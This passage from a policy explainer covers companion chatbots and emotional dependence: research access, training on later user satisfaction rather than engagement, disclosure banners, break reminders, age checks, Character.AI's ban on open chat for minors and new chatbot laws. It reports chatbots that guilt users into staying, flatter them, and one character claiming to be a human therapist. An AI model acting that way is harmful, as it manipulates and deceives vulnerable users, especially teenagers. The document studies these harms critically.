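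Users can donate their own chat histories, which requires little help from the company. But donors are self-selected, and researchers cannot tell from the chats which version of the model was used or how the company trained it. A company can also link consenting participants' usage records to their survey answers, as OpenAI did in its trial with MIT. For the most sensitive data, researchers could run their analyses on the company's computers and take away only the totals. They would need records of model versions, training signals and past retention tests, and the right to publish results the company dislikes.

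Companies can refuse access when it is voluntary. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), from Virginia, concludes that AI companies have not shown enough commitment to voluntarily confirming safety. It recommends laws that require transparency and enable independent public oversight.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already demand some of this information. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Rumage reports that the FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor chatbots' negative effects on minors. It also asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, enforce age limits, use personal information from conversations, and inform users and parents about risks.

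The FTC used Section 6(b), which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The questions about engagement and testing cover much of the information that outside researchers lack. A company could answer them by describing only its procedures, but the most useful answers would include the results of its experiments. The FTC can publish a report on what it learns, but it must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn about common practices without seeing any one company's test results.

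## Design changes and laws meant to prevent dependence

A company that finds that its chatbot fosters dependence can retrain the chatbot, change the app around it or restrict who may use it. Lawmakers can require any of these, though most of their rules so far concern warnings and crises. Telling users that they are talking to an AI, the measure researchers have tested most directly, seems to have little effect.

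### Rewarding what users think later

Changing the training target would address the cause of the problem. Chai labelled each reply by whether the user wrote back. A company could instead ask users a day or a week later whether they were glad they had the conversation, and train a reward model to predict their answers. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) want regulators to push companies in this direction by separating emotional support from engagement measures such as time spent and return visits.

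A company would probably combine the new signal with the old one. Let E be the estimated probability that the user keeps writing, L the estimated probability that the user is glad of the conversation a day later, and w the weight on L:

score = (1 − w)E + wL

In the invented example of a user who says goodnight to a Chai-style chatbot, E was 0.10 for the kind farewell and 0.45 for the guilt-inducing one. Suppose L is 0.80 for the kind farewell and 0.40 for the guilt-inducing one.

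| Weight on later judgement (w) | Score of the kind farewell | Score of the guilt-inducing farewell | Reply the app shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | Guilt-inducing |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.43 | Guilt-inducing |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.42 | Kind |

The app switches to the kind farewell only when w exceeds about 0.47, so a company could truthfully say that it trains on users' later judgement while its app still chooses the reply that makes them feel guilty.

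Later judgements are also harder to collect and interpret. Few users will answer a survey, and their answers do not show which of 200 replies shaped their judgement. A dependent user may sincerely say that she is glad she had every conversation, so a company would need to check the ratings against other measures of wellbeing. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support for using later judgements, because early ratings overestimated how much people would enjoy a warm chatbot later. The approach remains largely untested on companion apps.

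### Pleas, claims of feeling and memory

Removing pleas to stay when a user says goodbye is much simpler. The app can check any reply to a goodbye and replace one that pressures the user. The audit in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that the wellness app Flourish already works without such pressure. Nobody has tested whether the change reduces dependence, and a rule that covers only goodbyes would not affect notifications. JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, recommends a broader duty to make leaving a chat or deleting an account as easy as staying.

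Limits on chatbots claiming to have feelings are better supported, because Kirk and colleagues showed that relationship-seeking by chatbots increases attachment in adults. These limits would remove only part of the effect, because the topic of conversation also mattered. In the same trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

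According to JCOTS, Google's chatbot already has fixed safeguards of this kind, which stop it from expressing personal needs or acting as a companion to minors. On an app built for fiction, the same rule would prevent a character from saying that she is sad. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes a narrower rule, that a chatbot should say it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. This would still allow role-play but stop a character from insisting that it is a qualified human therapist, as one did in the audit by ParentsTogether Action.

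Companies have a commercial reason to resist measures meant to prevent dependence. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), a field experiment on a chatbot platform, found that a relational persona raised the number of sessions by about 7% and total session time by about 11%. A company that drops such a persona may lose some of that use to rivals that keep theirs.

The case for limiting memory is weaker. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap what a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, arguing that memory speeds up attachment. JCOTS suggests that minors' accounts should by default keep nothing from one chat to the next. But memory made little difference to attachment in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and forgetting has a drawback: a boy who has described abuse at home would have to describe it again in each new chat. Namvarpour and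 colleagues prefer to let users control the chatbot's memory and take their chat history with them when they leave. That seems worthwhile for privacy, even if it doesn't prevent dependence.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested reminders on 2,610 adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot about a real conflict, and the researchers had told the chatbot to take the participant's side. Three of the four groups saw a banner above the chat throughout.

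| Banner | Opinion of the chatbot | Opinion of the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | Less trusted, seemed less objective | No detectable change |
| The same warning, plus its harm to relationships and wellbeing | Less trusted, seemed less objective and of lower quality | No detectable change |

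People who saw either of the two stronger warnings also said they were less likely to return, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. These effects are small, but intention to return is the measured outcome closest to dependence. None of the banners changed how well understood people felt, which is much of a companion's appeal. The study covered one conversation per person, and it cannot rule out that the stronger warnings slightly weakened people's belief that they were in the right.

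Telling people what a chatbot is designed to do may work better than telling them only that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot built to persuade them. It shifted the views of those who knew only that it was an AI by 13.1 points, about as much as with no disclosure. When the disclosure also included the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. A companion app could tell users that the company earns more when they stay longer, though a teenager who loves a character may react differently from an adult talking to a chatbot built to persuade.

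Reminders might also do harm. Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study technology and health, argue in a commentary that reminders could distress users who already feel sad that their companion is not human and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts (University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). They also told The Independent that people may confide in a chatbot because it is not a person who might judge them. Their argument draws on related research, not a trial of reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect dependence and how best to word them.

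Even if reminding users that a chatbot isn't human does little good, that doesn't justify letting chatbots pose as people. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which introducing a chatbot as human modestly increased what people revealed, even though they knew it was untrue. Falsely presenting a chatbot as human can therefore do some harm.

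### Breaks, time limits and parental controls

A break reminder interrupts a long session and suggests stopping. California requires one for minors every three hours. A girl who chats in four 50-minute sessions a day uses the app for more than three hours but might never see a reminder, because no single session lasts that long. Showing reminders more often might make them less effective. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings inside chatbots, notes that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings.

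Designers of other apps have tried stronger interruptions. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists a dialog that appears after 20 minutes with the choice to leave or continue, and an interface that gradually obscures the screen. These interruptions may help someone who has lost track of time, but will probably be less helpful to someone who has already deleted the app twice and reinstalled it.

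A daily limit counts all sessions and does not rely on the user's self-control, but it can cut off a conversation at a bad moment or send the user to a rival app. The closest evidence is that the adult ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but most of them used it for work rather than company.

Parental controls let an adult set such limits. According to JCOTS, Meta says parents can block AI characters and see what topics their teenagers discuss with them. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says Character.AI's tools give parents reports on activity and time spent. But parents can manage only the apps they know about. In the forum posts that Berkane and colleagues studied, parents named a specific platform 45% of the time and teenagers about 67%. JCOTS adds that parents have to manage separate controls on many products, and that some of these controls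 work badly. Showing parents the hours spent is safer than showing them the chats, because a teenager who confides about a violent or hostile parent could be in danger if that parent reads the conversation.

### Age checks and their cost to privacy

Any protection for minors depends on knowing which users are minors. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) distinguishes four methods: verifying age with official documents, estimating it from a face or voice, inferring it from behaviour, and relying on parental consent. Asking users for their date of birth does not count as age assurance, since anyone can lie.

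Character.AI chose to estimate users' ages with a model, based partly on which characters they talk to, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, reports The Verge's *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. The company had about 20 million users, about 10% of them minors, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that the model catches 90% of minors and correctly clears 95% of adults. It would miss 200,000 minors and flag 900,000 adults, so one in three flagged users would be an adult who has to show identification or lose access.

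Age checks also raise privacy concerns for the young people they are meant to protect. One user in the Drexel research stopped using a platform that asked for a face scan because they feared exposure or hacking. Inferring age from conversations avoids the scan but requires a program to analyse private chats. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) develops such a program and advises against using its output alone for high-stakes decisions. It recommends human review and a way to appeal.

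These drawbacks are easier to justify when the age check limits access to something risky. If every user gets a chatbot that does not plead or claim to suffer, a company needs to check ages only for the features it restricts, such as romantic role-play. An adult mistaken for a minor then loses only those features.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. The company cited questions from regulators about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". By that reasoning, the conversation itself is a possible risk, not just sexual or violent content.

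Minors could still read their old chats and make videos. On November 25 the company also launched Stories, a form of interactive fiction (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*). Users pick characters and a genre and make choices as the plot unfolds. The format keeps some of the creative appeal but removes the open-ended exchange in which a character can respond to a bad day at school. Safety advocates were unconvinced, according to YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens*.

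The simplest workaround was to enter a false age. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned in its guide to the app that users could do this easily. Teenagers could also move to another companion app. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about the planned age checks alongside praise from child-safety advocates.

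Many users were upset, including one who wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days", according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. Not all users in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues opposed restrictions. Some wanted the company to block sexual content and set sensible limits while keeping the comfort and creativity, and some asked for time to adjust.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether suddenly losing a companion hurts attached users. The researchers identified 30 occasions when a company removed or altered a companion, including the Character.AI ban. For 19 of these, they compared Reddit posts and comments from the 90 days before the change with those from the 14 days after it, about 7.1 million in all. They used software to classify the language and unrelated forums to check for wider trends.

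After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, although the uncertainty range for the second estimate includes no change. The odds that a post expressed loneliness rose by 49% more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export chats, than when it offered help. This gap shrank by almost 4% a day, so under the model it would close after about ten days.

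Do and colleagues give no separate estimate for the Character.AI ban, and they found no reliable sign that changes aimed at vulnerable groups, including minors, had worse effects. They measured forums, not individuals, so an increase could mean that upset users posted more while others stayed silent. Their list of events also favours those that provoked complaints. Even so, the results support giving users notice and practical help.

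Character.AI gave about four weeks' notice. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning before an AI interaction ended reduced people's sense of loss, especially for those who were more attached. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) found that users who ended the relationship themselves reached more closure. A company could therefore invite teenagers to write a final scene before access ends. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests a similar idea, based on Tamagotchi virtual pets that grow up, find a partner and leave without dying.

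Nobody can yet say whether the ban reduced dependence or only moved it elsewhere. News reports and forum posts describe how teenagers reacted in the first weeks, but they do not show how many slept better, returned to friends, lied about their age or moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

OpenAI kept its chatbot open to minors but changed how it behaves. JCOTS describes a model that predicts from usage whether someone is under 18 and, if so, gives them a restricted version. Parents can link their accounts to a child's, and automated systems scan for severe distress. In August 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, for ages 13 to 17, with stronger protections around suicide, self-harm, and romantic or sexual chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026).

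By October a watchdog group had found that some of these protections did not work as intended and judged that the product posed an "unacceptable risk" to children (ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026)). The blogger Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that, in one small test, two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the test shows that the absence of a warning does not prove that all is well. Neither finding shows whether the teenage version makes users less dependent.

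### What the laws require

New York and California passed the first American laws on companion chatbots in 2025. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, several of them modelled on California's SB 243. China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. The table separates four kinds of duty that people often confuse in public debate.

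| Law or bill | Disclosure and breaks | Crisis response | Manipulative design | Age limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | Regular notice that the companion is AI | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts | None | None |
| California's SB 243 | Notice that the chatbot is AI; break reminders for minors every three hours | A protocol against suicide and self-harm content | None | None |
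| Common terms of the 2026 state laws and proposals | Notice at regular intervals | Referral to support services | Limits on unpredictable rewards and manipulative features for minors | Not a common term |
| China's draft measures | Reminder to pause after two hours | A person takes over when a user expresses suicidal intent | No design aimed at replacing social contact or inducing dependence; no obstruction when a user leaves | Guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companions |
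| SAFE BOTs Act (US bill) | Notice and a break reminder for minors after three hours | Referral to crisis hotlines | None | None |
| KIDS Act (US bill) | Notice, and break reminders for minors after three hours | Crisis resources for minors | Parental controls and stricter default privacy settings | None for chatbots in general |
| GUARD Act (US bill) | Notice at regular intervals | No chatbot may encourage minors to harm themselves | None | No AI companions for minors |

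New York's law took effect on November 5, 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it. California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Attorneys general enforce most of the newer state laws, and JCOTS expects enforcement to be difficult because their offices have few staff and many other consumer problems to handle. None of the lawsuits and investigations that JCOTS listed in August 2026 relies on the New York or California law, so there is little evidence yet of how either works in practice.

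As of August 2026, the House of Representatives had passed the KIDS Act, but Congress had enacted none of the federal bills. The SAFE BOTs Act would fund a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health, but it would also stop states from passing their own laws on the same matters.

The American laws focus on disclosure and crisis response. Those duties may save lives, but they do little about a chatbot that keeps a healthy 14-year-old up until 2 a.m. every night. The limits on manipulative design come closer to addressing that problem, and the Chinese draft goes furthest because it addresses the purpose of the design. But purpose is hard to prove, since a company that trains on conversation length can say it only wanted to make the chatbot enjoyable. Regulators could more easily check compliance with a specific duty, such as reporting which signals the company uses in training.

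A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have gone beyond design rules by requiring large operators to identify users who are developing emotional dependence and to reduce the risk. Legislators sent it for further study. Most users flagged this way would probably not be developing dependence, so a flag would justify only a mild response.

### Support, speech and the definition of a companion

Ambrose (2026), who writes for a technology think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that bans and age verification repeat failed approaches from social media and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. This objection is strongest for a teenager who has nobody else to talk to. It is much weaker against a rule on pleas or notifications, which would leave the support in place.

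Companion apps are also unreliable in health emergencies. JCOTS cites a test of 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent health emergencies, in which companions responded appropriately 22.2% of the time and general-purpose chatbots more than 80%. A ban could therefore lead a teenager in crisis to a safer general-purpose chatbot or to a worse companion app.

The First Amendment, which Character.AI invoked against Garcia's suit, could also be an obstacle to these laws, though JCOTS considers it too early to say whether companies will challenge them on this ground. Rules about the app, such as requiring an easy exit or banning notifications at night, seem more likely to survive a challenge than a rule against telling a user "I'll miss you". Supporters of such a rule can argue that it targets a sales tactic aimed at children, but courts have not yet settled how broadly that argument applies.

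Which products a law covers may matter more than any single duty it imposes. In a 2025 survey of British 13- to 17-year-olds cited by JCOTS, 79% had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the one they preferred. A law limited to products sold as companions would miss most of that use. Shi and colleagues therefore want SB 243 to unambiguously cover general-purpose chatbots. They point to a trial that MIT ran with OpenAI, in which a month of daily personal conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's preference for discussing personal issues with a human by 10.3% and raised their preference for AI by 11.6%. Preferences hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal topics. The trial measured adults' stated preferences, but it used a general-purpose chatbot that had not been told to act like a companion.

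A very broad definition could instead impose break reminders on a homework tutor or a bank's help desk. California exempted smart speakers and video games at the industry's request, and several advocacy groups withdrew their support for the bill after such changes. JCOTS proposes basing exemptions on what a product can do. A chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations, or that ends them after three hours, could face lighter duties whatever its maker calls it. Under that approach, ChatGPT would count as a companion chatbot when it remembers a lonely boy and asks about his day, unlike a shop's returns assistant.
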